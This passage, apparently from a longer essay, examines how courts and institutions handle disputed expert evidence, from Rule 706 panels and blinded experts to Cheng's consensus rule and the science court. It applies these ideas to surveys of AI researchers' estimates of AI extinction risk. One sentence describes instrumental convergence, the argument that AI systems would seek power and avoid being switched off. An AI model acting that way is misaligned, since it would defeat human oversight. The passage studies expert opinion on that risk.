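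Most were not against the idea, but they thought few cases needed it, and they were used to a system in which the parties present the evidence. They also faced practical obstacles. A judge may not realise until shortly before trial that the parties' experts will not help her understand the issue. She then has to find someone suitable and make both sides pay for a witness who may ruin one side's case. Judges who did appoint an expert usually found the person themselves, often through personal or professional contacts.

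*Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (Sidak, 2013) argues that judges should use Rule 706 more. Sidak may be right, but he isn't quite neutral on the question because he gets work under the rule. Judge Richard Posner nominated him as the neutral expert on damages in two patent cases.

### Four scientists and 27,000 lawsuits

*Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) is the most detailed account of a Rule 706 appointment. It covers litigation in which women with silicone gel breast implants claimed that the silicone had given them immune and connective tissue diseases. More than 27,000 of their federal cases went to Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama, who had to prepare them for trial.

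One of the manufacturers suggested a neutral panel in 1994. Pointer declined because it would be expensive and the science was changing fast. By 1996 judges in New York and Oregon were looking for neutral experts, and the women's lawyers feared that local panels would lead judges to exclude their experts. They asked Pointer for one national panel, which one lawyer called "our last chance to keep the right to jury trials alive". The manufacturers now objected, and Pointer wondered in a footnote whether they secretly wanted the panel, like Br'er Rabbit, the folk-tale rabbit who begs not to be thrown into the briar patch where he wants to go.

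Pointer left the search to a selection panel made up of a law professor, a mathematician, a physicist with legal training and three doctors. Over six months they telephoned hundreds of scientists. They wanted active researchers with no significant ties to the parties, who had neither studied implants nor taken a side on whether implants caused disease. They spent about half their time checking for conflicts of interest. One candidate said on the telephone that he had none, but then would not confirm it on a signed form. A manufacturer had paid him a five-figure sum for testifying six months earlier.

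Pointer appointed all four people they nominated: the immunologist Betty Diamond, the epidemiologist Barbara Hulka, the toxicologist Nancy Kerkvliet and the rheumatologist Peter Tugwell. Each had refused at least once. He asked them whether published research gave a scientific basis for concluding that implants caused the diseases. He also asked whether reasonable scientists might disagree with their answer, which jurors can't learn from hearing one expert on each side.

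The selection panel had told candidates to expect four to six hours of work a week for about a year. The parties then sent more than 2,000 documents, and the report took over two years. It came out in November 1998 and strongly favoured the manufacturers. Hulka found no association between implants and any connective tissue disease. Kerkvliet concluded that most of the animal evidence suggested silicone did not cause or worsen autoimmune disease. Diamond and Tugwell thought many of the studies were poor, with unsuitable comparison groups or unverified symptoms. Neither found a distinctive illness caused by silicone.

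The women's lawyers demanded the scientists' notes, and Pointer made the panel hand over even what they had written in the margins of articles. The lawyers also learned that one member had asked a manufacturer for money to support a medical conference unrelated to implants. During screening, this member had disclosed $5,000 from one manufacturer but not $500 from another. The second company had also paid the member $750 for attending a half-day conference, and its foreign subsidiary was funding work by a statistician who helped with the report. Nobody had checked the statistician for conflicts of interest. After the press reported this, the lawyers asked Pointer to dismiss the panel and withdraw its report.

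Pointer refused. He found the member's work impartial and said his own instructions had left room for such contacts. He added that disqualifying everyone with industry funding would have excluded many of the academics best able to help. But he let the lawyers question the member about the money at length, because Rule 706 gives parties the right to cross-examine. The member threatened to resign but then answered the questions. Pointer described a "cultural chasm" between scientists, who criticise the research, and lawyers, who also look for the researcher's motives.

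The panel cost about $940,000, and the courts paid most of it. The parties paid at least $1.16 million more for lawyers to represent the four scientists, and editing the videotapes of their testimony had cost another $165,000 by the end of 2000. The total was nearly $2.3 million, or about $84 for each of the 27,000 cases. In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones spent only about $76,000 on four scientific advisers, who finished in about four months. But he had only about 70 cases, so his advisers cost roughly $1,100 a case. He found them through his first cousin, a prominent biochemist, and the parties' lawyers had little say in the choice.

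Pointer had planned for juries around the country to watch the videotapes, but the tapes were still not ready in March 2001, by which time most of the cases had settled. The written report had more effect: it reduced what the women could get for claims of systemic disease, and judges cited it when they excluded the women's experts. In one federal case, the judge didn't let the jury hear the panel's findings, and the jury awarded $10 million. The judge later overturned the award because the record contained no reliable scientific evidence for it.

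The manufacturers' lawyers generally liked the process and most of the women's lawyers did not, so their opinions are little help in judging it. A better sign that it worked is that other independent scientists, including an Institute of Medicine committee, reviewed the research and reached similar conclusions. But the panel had not shown that implants were safe in every way, and regulators have since linked them to a rare lymphoma, which nobody had asked the four scientists about.

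### England's duty to the court

English courts mostly let the parties choose their experts but try to make those experts serve the court. The best-known statement of an expert's duties comes from a 1993 case about a ship, the *Ikarian Reefer*, which had run aground and caught fire. The insurers said the owners had arranged it. Mr Justice Cresswell thought some of the experts had misunderstood their role and made the trial longer, so he listed their duties to the court. An expert should give an independent opinion, state the assumptions behind it, and not leave out facts that count against it. She should also say when a question is outside her field, and tell the other side if she changes her mind. The Court of Appeal approved the list but decided Cresswell had been wrong about whether the owners were responsible.

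Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, in force since 1999, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to whoever is paying. Where opinion on a question varies, her report must summarise the range and explain her own position. This could help with the selection effect, since an expert who sincerely holds an unusual view must still tell the judge what her colleagues think. The weakness is that the lawyer picks the expert who describes the range.

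There is little evidence on how much the duty changes what experts write. Short's small experiment, described earlier, found no detectable effect. Clients can also still put pressure on experts. In *Jones v Kaney* (2011), a psychologist hired by an injured man signed a joint statement with the opposing expert that badly damaged the man's claim. The UK Supreme Court allowed him to sue her for negligence. Most of the judges doubted that this would stop experts from making honest concessions, but an expert who is about to make one may still think about the risk of being sued.

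An English judge can also order the two sides to share a single joint expert. Both sides instruct the expert, can send written questions, and normally split the fee. If they can't agree on whom to appoint, the court can choose from a list they have prepared or select someone another way. This is much cheaper than each side hiring its own expert, and it works well for routine questions, such as the cost of repairing a roof. It is riskier when experts in the field disagree, because the judge may hear only one view. In *Daniels v Walker* (2000), the Court of Appeal accepted that a party with good reason to be unhappy with a joint report could get permission to consult its own expert.

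### Opposing experts on the stand together

One lawyer in the implant litigation thought hired experts had been more candid when they had to speak in front of neutral specialists. Concurrent evidence, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing", is meant to produce the same candour by having the opposing experts testify together. Australian tribunals began using it in the 1970s, and English courts adopted it much later.

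In the solvent case, the two toxicologists would first write separate reports, then meet without the lawyers and list what they agreed and disagreed about, with reasons. At trial they would sit side by side, and the judge would take them through the disagreements one at a time, perhaps beginning with how much solvent the worker had inhaled. Each would answer, comment on the other's answer and question the other. The lawyers would ask their questions afterwards. The manufacturer's toxicologist could no longer rely on the lawyer failing to notice a missing control group, because the other toxicologist would notice it.

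In 2016 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, published a study of concurrent evidence, in which opposing experts testify together. It was based largely on surveys of judges, lawyers and experts who had used the method. Judges were generally enthusiastic because they found it easier to compare the experts on each point and thought it saved court time, but courts were not using it very often. The study measured participants' opinions of the hearings, and a judge who finds a disagreement easier to follow may still pick the wrong side. The method may also favour a fluent expert over a better one who hates arguing in public.

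English and Australian judges usually decide civil cases without a jury, so they can question the experts until they are satisfied. It is less clear how well the method would work for twelve jurors. In the AI experiments described earlier, cooperation between experts worked better than debate only for the weakest judges.

### German courts choose first

In Germany the court normally chooses the expert in a civil case. The judge often picks someone from an official list of sworn specialists, but must accept an expert both parties agree on. The judge also tells the expert which questions to answer. The expert usually writes a report and can be made to answer questions about it in court. A party can object to the expert for apparent bias, on the same grounds as for a judge. It may also pay for a private report, and the judge must address any serious conflict between that report and the court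 expert's. The parties can therefore still contest the evidence, but they start from an opinion that neither of them commissioned.

In a 1985 article, the American legal historian John Langbein recommended German procedure to the United States. A court-appointed German expert has no client to please, but one who depends on court work has a reason to please judges and may learn to avoid awkward or uncertain conclusions. It would be hard to tell from outcomes which country's experts are more accurate, because German judges also run the investigation and decide civil cases without juries.

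### Keeping the client's name from the expert

A court-appointed expert needs a willing judge. The scheme proposed by Robertson (2010), in *Blind Expertise*, needs only a lawyer who thinks it will help win the case. With some details from Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, which promotes the idea, it would go like this in the solvent case:

1. The worker's lawyer tells an intermediary what kind of expert he wants and hands over a file of the facts.
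2. The intermediary picks a qualified toxicologist who is willing to testify for either side, perhaps at random from a screened list.
3. She reads the file without knowing who asked for her opinion, and writes a report.
4. The intermediary sends the report to the lawyer, who decides whether to use it.
5. If he does, the lawyer prepares her for deposition and trial as usual, but her main opinion is already in writing. She tells the jury how the blinding worked.

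If the report is bad for the worker, the lawyer can keep it secret and hire a toxicologist in the ordinary way. Robertson argues that lawyers would not try the scheme without this option. A lawyer who uses a blinded opinion must disclose any others he obtained on the same question, so he can't ask five blinded experts and show the jury only the most favorable answer. The Civil Jury Project's version doesn't allow a second attempt.

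Blinding is most useful when most experts in a field agree. If 95 out of 100 toxicologists reject the worker's theory and each side asks one blinded expert, the worker has a 5% chance of a favourable report and the manufacturer a 95% chance. The jury would then hear two blinded experts contradict each other less than 5% of the time. About 90% of the time, only the manufacturer would have a favourable expert.

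The scheme is weaker when many people sue over the same product. If a thousand workers' lawyers each asked one blinded expert, about 50 would get a favourable report, and each of the 50 could truthfully say he had asked only once. The lawyer also chooses what goes into the file. If he leaves out the ventilation records, the toxicologist may honestly reach the wrong conclusion, and the opposing lawyer will have to point that out.

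Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, tested whether blinding experts would affect jurors' decisions. They showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial, scripted so that the doctor really was negligent, with an expert on each side. When neither expert was blinded, 46% of jurors found negligence. A blinded expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called him. That would raise the share finding negligence to about 63% if the plaintiff's expert was blinded, or lower it to about 30% if the doctor's was. A blinded expert also moved the damages by more than $100,000 in his side's favour.

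So a lawyer has a good reason to try blinding. But jurors also believed the blinded expert who defended the doctor, and he was wrong. The experiment shows that jurors trust blinded experts more, but it didn't test whether blinded experts are right more often, which would justify that trust. The experiment by Murrie and colleagues gives some reason to expect they would be, since merely knowing the client's side changed some scores.

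*Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* reports a later set of mock trials in which blinding made experts more credible when juries deliberated, although other facts of the case and jurors' cultural values also mattered a good deal. In a criminal case, a blinded expert helped the defence but not the prosecution.

In a test with real doctors, researchers at the University of North Carolina sent 31 radiologists six CT scans, one of them from a malpractice suit, without saying which, according to Live Science's *Use of Expert Testimony Questioned in Malpractice*. Spokane Journal of Business' *Study questions use of paid experts in malpractice cases* (2010) reports that the 31 disagreed with the conclusions of four paid experts in the suit. The comparison covers only one scan, and the 31 also didn't know what had happened to the patient. A reader who knows that something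 went wrong can more easily find signs of it, so hindsight may explain the disagreement as much as payment does.

### Neutral experts have opinions too

An expert with no client may still have an unusual view. In the earlier example, the toxicologists' estimates average 50%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If a judge appoints one of them at random, the jury hears a figure that is typically about ten points from the field's average. The table compares this with other ways of getting an estimate, assuming every expert is honest. "Typical" means the root-mean-square distance, which counts large misses more heavily.

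| Estimate the jury adopts | Typical distance from the field's average |
|---|---|
| One neutral expert, chosen at random | 10 points |
| Average of four neutral experts | 5 points |
| Midpoint between two retained experts, each the most favourable of ten | 4 points |
| The same, but the worker's lawyer could afford to consult only two | 7 points |
| Either one of the two retained experts, each the most favourable of ten | 16 points |

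Jurors who took the midpoint between two equally well-funded partisans would do better than jurors who trusted one neutral expert, while those who picked one of the partisans would do much worse. Real jurors probably do some of both, and many questions have no midpoint, so the table doesn't show which method is best. It does suggest that a court that wants a neutral opinion should ask several people, as Pointer did.

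Looking for experts without a fixed opinion can also exclude those who know most. In Oregon, a prominent rheumatologist wrote in a newspaper that implants did not cause connective tissue disease. Most of the state's other rheumatologists endorsed the article, which disqualified them all from advising Jones, so he ended up with one from Seattle. A court that insisted on AI researchers with no public view on catastrophe would exclude many who have studied the question.

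Critics also worry that jurors will give a court-appointed expert too much weight. Judges told Cecil and Willging that the outcomes of cases with such an expert had nearly always agreed with the expert's advice, but we would expect the same if the experts were usually right. In a 1991 experiment, Nancy Brekke and colleagues played mock jurors a simulated rape trial and found little sign that a court-appointed expert swayed them more easily than one called by a party. Jurors may also give a neutral expert too little weight, for example by treating a court-appointed toxicologist as no more reliable than the two called by the parties.

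### The climate chapter in a manual for judges

Judges can also read about a scientific field in the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine publish for them. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, told Eos that she had used it "to supplement, and sometimes to supplant, what the lawyers were telling me" (*Climate science has no place in scientific reference manual for judges*, 2026). The manual could therefore count for more with her than the testimony in court, even though no lawyer could cross-examine it.

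The fourth edition came out on 31 December 2025, with a new 90-page chapter on climate science. At the time, plaintiffs in nearly two dozen lawsuits were seeking money from fossil fuel companies for climate damage. Jessica Wentz, an environmental lawyer, and Radley Horton, a climate scientist, wrote the chapter. Both were affiliated with Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law. On 29 January 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general demanded that the chapter be removed. They complained that it was advocacy and that Wentz and Horton had not consulted anyone who disagreed with their idea of the consensus.

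The Federal Judicial Center removed the chapter on 6 February. Its director announced the removal in a one-sentence letter (Bloomberg Government, *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash*, 2026) and gave no reason (Green Building Law Update, *Climate change chapter omitted from federal courts reference manual on scientific evidence*, 2026). Wentz and Horton answered the attorneys general later that month in *Authors' Defense of the "Reference Guide on Climate Science"* (2026). Another 28 contributors to the manual called the removal a political attack. In an open letter quoted in *'Political Attack': Scientists Condemn Removal of Climate Chapter*, they said the removal left judges without a tool for evaluating "adversarially hired and paid witnesses".

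The National Academies at first kept the chapter on their own website. Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, said a committee of judges and scientists had overseen it and anonymous experts had reviewed it. In July President Trump said he was ordering officials to look at the Academies' federal funding. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reported that the Academies took the chapter down on 7 August while they reviewed how they had produced it. They said the review was not about whether climate science is valid.

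The attorneys general had a weak argument for balance. They wanted the chapter to cite the people who wrote a 2025 Energy Department report that played down the dangers of climate change and that many climate scientists had heavily criticised. Giving such views equal space in the manual would create the same false impression as a trial with one expert on each side when most experts in the field agree.

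Their complaint about the authors' connections is harder to dismiss. Pielke, a critic of the chapter, says in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* (2026) that its sections on linking extreme weather to climate change took more than 40% of their text from a 2020 article. Its lead author, Michael Burger, directs the Sabin Center and also works with the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies. If Pielke is right, judges were reading passages from a lawyer linked to one side in a book they had good reason to think neutral. The passages could still be accurate. But when a member of Pointer's panel turned out to have taken money from a manufacturer, the women's lawyers could question the member about it under oath, and the judge explained in writing why he was keeping the report. The manual had no such procedure, so the chapter was removed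 without anyone having to identify a mistake in it.

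## Should a non-expert weigh the arguments or follow the field?

A judge reading the reference manual's chapter on toxicology may want to learn enough to follow the argument in her courtroom, or only to know what toxicologists think. In 1993 the American law professors Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller called the first approach education and the second deference. An expert educates jurors by explaining the evidence until they can reach their own conclusion, whereas jurors who defer adopt the expert's conclusion without being able to check it.

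American courts mostly expect experts to educate jurors, who then judge for themselves. Under Oklahoma's standard instruction, jurors are "not required to surrender" their own judgment to a witness because of that person's training (Cheng 2022, *The Consensus Rule*). Malpractice law has traditionally been an exception. Jurors decide what doctors customarily do and hold the defendant to that standard, without asking whether the custom is wise.

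### Brewer's objection

Scott Brewer, a law professor and philosopher, argued in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998) that when experts disagree, a lay judge can't properly weigh their arguments or choose which expert to follow. General rules of reasoning will help her catch a contradiction, but without scientific training she can't tell whether a result in mice applies to people. If she prefers the expert with better credentials, she has to know which credentials matter for this question, and often both experts have good ones. A confident manner is an even weaker guide, because lawyers pay for experts who have it. Her choice may turn out to be right, but only by luck. Brewer thought that litigants deserve a decision with better grounds, which he called intellectual due process, and that someone with both legal authority and scientific training should make it.

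One reply is that a judge may do somewhat better than the coin toss that "arbitrary" suggests. A juror who can pick the better expert 70% of the time gains something, as the earlier example of two unequal toxicologists showed. Brewer could answer that the experiments on mock jurors give little reason to expect 70% accuracy.

Erica Beecher-Monas, another law professor, puts more of the blame on judges' habits. She argues that many judges skip the science and rely on convenient rules with little scientific basis, so they exclude evidence that no scientist would question and admit evidence that has no foundation. That implies a more diligent judge could do better. Allen (2015), in *A Note To My Philosophical Friends About Expertise And Legal Systems*, objects to treating this as purely a question of knowledge, since evidence law also has to keep trials manageable and serve wider social and political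 purposes. A court may reasonably accept a shaky choice between experts because the dispute has to end, but someone wondering whether AI will kill them has less reason to accept one.

### Goldman's five sources in a courtroom

Goldman agrees that a novice usually can't share an expert's reasons, but thinks the novice may still have grounds to believe that one expert's reasons are better than another's. How well a jury can judge this depends on which of Goldman's five sources of evidence are available at trial.

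Jurors hear the experts' arguments and can check some of the statements in them, such as whether the toxicologist visited the factory, but not most of the chemistry. Goldman suggests they can use the rest indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if jurors can't judge the answers. He warns that quick, polished replies are weak evidence of expertise, because a coached witness can give them too. The inference is weaker in ordinary cross-examination, because the lawyer decides which objections the expert gets to answer. It works better in concurrent evidence, where the experts question each other.

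Trials are much worse at showing how many other experts agree. The jury usually hears one expert on each side, and even a full count could mislead. If a guru's thousand followers believe whatever he says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

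Suppose the first toxicologist's testimony leaves a juror 80% confident that she is right, or odds of four to one. If the second would agree with her 90% of the time whether or not she was right, his agreement adds nothing. If he would agree 90% of the time when she was right but only 45% of the time when she was wrong, his agreement doubles the odds and raises the juror's confidence to about 89%. He can add this evidence without running his own experiment, as long as he has read her work critically enough that he might have caught a mistake.

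Jurors also hear a lot about credentials. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, because a university gives a doctorate to someone who has mastered what its professors accept. So a degree helps show that a witness belongs to a field, but it is little evidence of whether the field is sound.

Disclosure and cross-examination reveal experts' interests and biases fairly well, at least financial ones. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Evidence of bias is most useful when only one expert has something to gain, and it fails when a whole field shares a bias, perhaps because everyone in it competes for grants by exaggerating what the research shows.

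Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence. In his example, only someone with special knowledge could say in 2000 whether an eclipse would darken Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see who was right. Jurors rarely get evidence like this. The toxicologist's report lists the cases in which she testified, but a verdict for her client doesn't prove that her chemistry was correct.

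### Cheng's consensus rule

Edward Cheng, who trained as a lawyer and a statistician, accepts that jurors can't judge the science and would stop asking them to. Under his consensus rule, when the relevant scientists believe a fact that takes special knowledge to assess, the jury would have to treat it as established. Jurors in the solvent case would decide whether toxicologists believe the solvent can damage kidneys, which they could do without knowing any toxicology.

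Both sides would still hire experts, but the experts would testify about what their colleagues think. They could cite a national academy report or a review of all the published studies. Cheng also suggests mapping which papers cite which, or having two opposed researchers write a joint statement. If no reasonable juror could doubt what the field believes, the judge could decide the question herself, and an appeals court could set a precedent that would hold until the science changed.

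Cheng uses "consensus" to mean something between a bare majority and unanimity. Some experts may disagree with a position, but all reasonable experts would accept that it represents their field. He won't set a percentage, because that would encourage the parties to manipulate it. If there is no consensus, the jury decides as it does now, though it should choose a view that some school of experts holds rather than invent its own. The worker would then not lose automatically, whereas he might if a judge used the Frye test to exclude his expert.

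American law has done something like this before. In several paternity cases, including Charlie Chaplin's, juries found that a man was the father although blood tests had ruled him out. A model law from the early 1950s required courts to accept the result if all the experts concluded that the man was not the father, and to consider the rest of the evidence if the experts disagreed.

### Who belongs to the field?

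Almost any belief can look like a consensus if the field is defined narrowly enough. Handwriting examiners long trusted handwriting comparison, and Cheng concedes that under his rule, courts would have ignored the three outside academics who attacked it in 1989. He thinks the consensus had clearly broken by 2009, when a National Research Council report questioned the practices of forensic examiners, and that courts could not have known earlier that the critics were right. He would let courts decide case by case who belongs to the field. But deciding whether a statistician's opinion of handwriting comparison should count takes some understanding of what might be wrong with the method, which is the kind of knowledge jurors lack.

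The sociologist Robert Evans would give more of this work to judges, who would use consensus reasoning at a revised hearing on admissibility, as he and two colleagues propose in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* (Caudill, Collins and Evans, 2024). Schachtman Law's *Further Thoughts on Cheng's Consensus Rule* objects more bluntly that Cheng would throw out the judicial screening that the Supreme Court and Rule 702 require, which Cheng acknowledges. The stronger practical worry is that lawyers would look for experts who sincerely misjudge what their colleagues think. That mistake is at least easier to expose than a mistake about the science itself, because someone can ask the colleagues.

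The rule works less well for new questions. Doctors dismissed the idea that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, but the two researchers who proposed it later won a Nobel Prize. Cheng replies that most ideas a field rejects really are wrong, and that a jury can't spot the exception in two weeks. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author worries about extinction from AI, expresses some sympathy for slow scientific standards but also fear that they could be deadly here. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, perhaps eighty years before scientists broadly agreed that it would. We may not have that long with AI. When researchers tried to repeat a 2025 experiment on whether AI tools speed up programmers, the design broke down because people did not want to risk having to work without the tools.

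If experts in a field share an interest, their consensus may reflect it. Cheng would still defer until other experts break the agreement, because people who are allowed to override a good rule tend to do so too often. For example, clinicians predict which patients will be dangerous less accurately when they can make exceptions to a statistical formula. Deferring is a reasonable bet over thousands of cases, but it would not have helped the people convicted on the supposed signs of arson. AI experts also have different interests depending on their group. Many machine-learning researchers earn their living by building the technology, while many safety researchers depend on funders who think it is dangerous.

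### What AI researchers said

A large 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues shows how the rule could apply to AI. They wrote to people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of about 15%. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high figures.

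Estimates varied with the wording of the question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years. Researchers asked specifically about humans losing control of AI gave a median of 10%, although that is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. A narrower danger can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the figures look more like rough impressions than calculations.

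Müller and Bostrom (2016) questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The experts put the chance that machine superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. "Bad" covers much more than extinction, so comparing this survey with the 2023 one doesn't show whether experts became less worried. The 2023 answers are also three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

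If a court had applied Cheng's rule to machine-learning researchers in 2023, it could have reported that they did not expect AI to wipe out or permanently disempower humanity. Their mean estimate of the probability was 16.2%, so no more than about a third of them can have answered 50% or higher, even if everyone else said zero. The court could also have reported that they did not think the risk negligible, because at least half said 5% or more. A witness would have been wrong to tell legislators either that the field dismisses the danger or that it expects catastrophe.

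Grace's survey offers less support for a claim of consensus. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to build superintelligence, says there is broad agreement that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. It cites the hundreds of prominent people who signed the 2023 extinction statement, but they were not chosen as a sample of the field. It also reports that 38% of respondents in Grace's survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) puts the share between 37.8% and 51.4%. That is a large share, but Cheng would hardly call it a consensus.

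### Three communities, three answers

The chemists who designed the solvent know its structure best, but the court needs toxicologists to testify about its effect on kidneys. With AI catastrophe, it isn't clear which experts fill the toxicologists' role. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but few have studied how one might cause a disaster. Safety researchers have, but many chose the job because they were already worried, so the selection effect applies here too. Professional forecasters have records that anyone can check, but mostly on questions that are answered within a year or two.

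Smaller surveys suggest how much the choice matters. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, sent a survey to 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting shorter-term questions.

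| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with no date | 5% |
| People working on long-term AI risk, 2021 | Drastic loss of the future's value because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | 30% |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

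The rows are not strictly comparable, because a drastic loss of value could happen without anyone dying, and some estimates have no time limit. The last two rows are estimates for the same question, and the specialists' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. This could be because the specialists understand something the superforecasters missed, or because thinking about a danger all day makes it seem more likely.

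Self-selection can move the figure further. At a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question before the talks began, and their mean answer was 50.5%. That audience was not an expert community, but a survey that 85% of researchers did not answer has a milder form of the same self-selection problem.

Individual estimates help even less in finding a field's view. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) collects three in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An average of the three would be meaningless because their dates and conditions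 differ.

A court could not simply declare one of these communities the right one. It would do better to report each community's answers separately, with the exact question it answered, and to ask people from each why they think the others are wrong.

### When the experts are divided

When a field is divided, Cheng advises choosing between its existing schools of thought, and AI seems to have at least two. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they tended to see AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent that people may not be able to control. Most agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and avoid being switched off.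 The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or they might never have looked them up because the subject seemed far-fetched.

A report on a divided field can therefore show a legislator how many experts hold each view, what both sides accept, and whether those who reject an argument have heard it.

Wide disagreement among experts is itself evidence, mainly against certainty. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, individual estimates of AI risk range from practically zero to 99.9%, the figure given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Anyone near either end has to explain how they can be so sure when well-informed colleagues looking at much the same evidence are not. A listener should also give little weight to any single witness's exact figure, since an equally qualified witness might have given one ten times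 as large or a tenth as large.

Disagreement among experts doesn't mean that the chance is 50% or that the risk is small. Suppose nine experts say 1% and one says 50%. The median is 1%, but a listener who trusts all ten equally should use the average, which is 5.9%. The one expert who says 50% contributes 5 of those 5.9 percentage points. Deciding whether she deserves equal trust is the novice-expert problem again, and counting how many experts hold each view won't solve it.

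Even if the field agreed on a figure, that would not settle what to do about it. Cheng would have citizens defer to experts only on facts, so climate scientists would say whether people are warming the planet, and citizens would decide whether stopping it is worth the cost. Stuart Russell's limit for AI risk, one chance in 100 million a year, is partly a judgment about how much danger people should accept, and a juror has as much right to an opinion on that as he does.

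## Have adversarial hearings worked for large technological risks?

In 1967, Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed an institution, later called the science court, to separate questions of fact from questions of policy. Scientists would argue a disputed technical fact in front of other scientists, and elected politicians would then decide on policy.

### Kantrowitz's science court

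Garfield, in *Contemplating a Science Court*, gives the usual case for the idea: politicians lack the expertise to weigh complex technical data, and facts get mangled in political argument. A presidential advisory group set up a task force to develop the proposal, and Kantrowitz (1977), in *Science Court Experiment*, described the aim as determining the state of scientific fact when a controversial policy decision depends on it. If the government were considering a ban on the solvent, the procedure would have gone roughly like this:

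1. The responsible agency separates the factual question ("Does the solvent damage kidneys at 10 parts per million?") from the policy question ("Should we ban it?").
2. Each side appoints scientists as its advocates.
3. Both sides accept a panel of judges, who are capable scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the dispute.
4. Each side lists the facts it relies on, and the other side accepts or challenges each one.
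5. The advocates argue about the challenged facts in front of the judges and cross-examine each other.
6. The judges publish what they believe to be true and how sure they are, and recommend no policy.

The fourth step might have been the most useful, because it would have shown how much the two sides already agreed on. If the judges found the evidence inconclusive, politicians would have had to decide on that basis.

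The task force consisted of Kantrowitz; Frederick Seitz, the president of Rockefeller University; and Donald Kennedy, a Stanford biologist. In May 1976, they had not decided how much of the argument should be written and how much oral, or chosen an issue for a trial run (Physics Today, 1976), and they never held one.

The best opportunity to hold a science court came in Minnesota in 1977, when farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line across their land. Governor Rudy Perpich offered one on the line's health effects. The farmers also wanted to argue about whether anyone needed the line and why it had to cross farms, and the two sides never agreed on what the court should decide. The physicist Barry Casper had objected in 1976 that the most important disagreements about technology are seldom purely factual. A court limited to facts could draw attention away from those disagreements, and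 whoever chose the factual question would have considerable influence over the result.

Critics also doubted that anyone could find judges who were both competent and neutral. They feared that an adversarial format would push scientists into more extreme positions, and that people would treat a provisional finding as final because a "court" had made it. Kantrowitz could reply that politicians were already hearing partisan scientists, without cross-examination or published findings. That fairly answers the complaint about partisanship, but it doesn't help when the two sides can't agree on a question.

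### Three scientists and a sweetener

The closest thing to a working science court was a panel that the FDA set up to judge aspartame, the artificial sweetener sold as NutraSweet. FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981) gives the history. After the agency approved aspartame in July 1974, two people objected: John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied how amino acids damage animals' brains, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer. They gave up their right to a formal hearing in exchange for the FDA's first Public Board of Inquiry, made up of three scientists from outside the agency.

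Before the board met, FDA investigators found problems in the records of the manufacturer, G. D. Searle. An agency task force called some of Searle's studies questionable, according to the FDA's timeline, and the agency suspended its approval of aspartame in December 1975. Auditors then spent more than two years checking 15 of the most important aspartame studies and concluded that they were authentic. So the most serious doubts about the evidence came from people reading laboratory records, years before anyone testified.

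Olney, Searle and the FDA's Bureau of Foods each nominated scientists for the board. The acting commissioner chose Walle Nauta, a brain scientist, Peter Lampert, a pathologist, and Vernon Young, a nutritional biochemist. Olney had meanwhile raised a second worry, that aspartame might cause brain tumours. The Bureau disagreed, but the new commissioner, Donald Kennedy from the science court task force, put the question on the agenda anyway.

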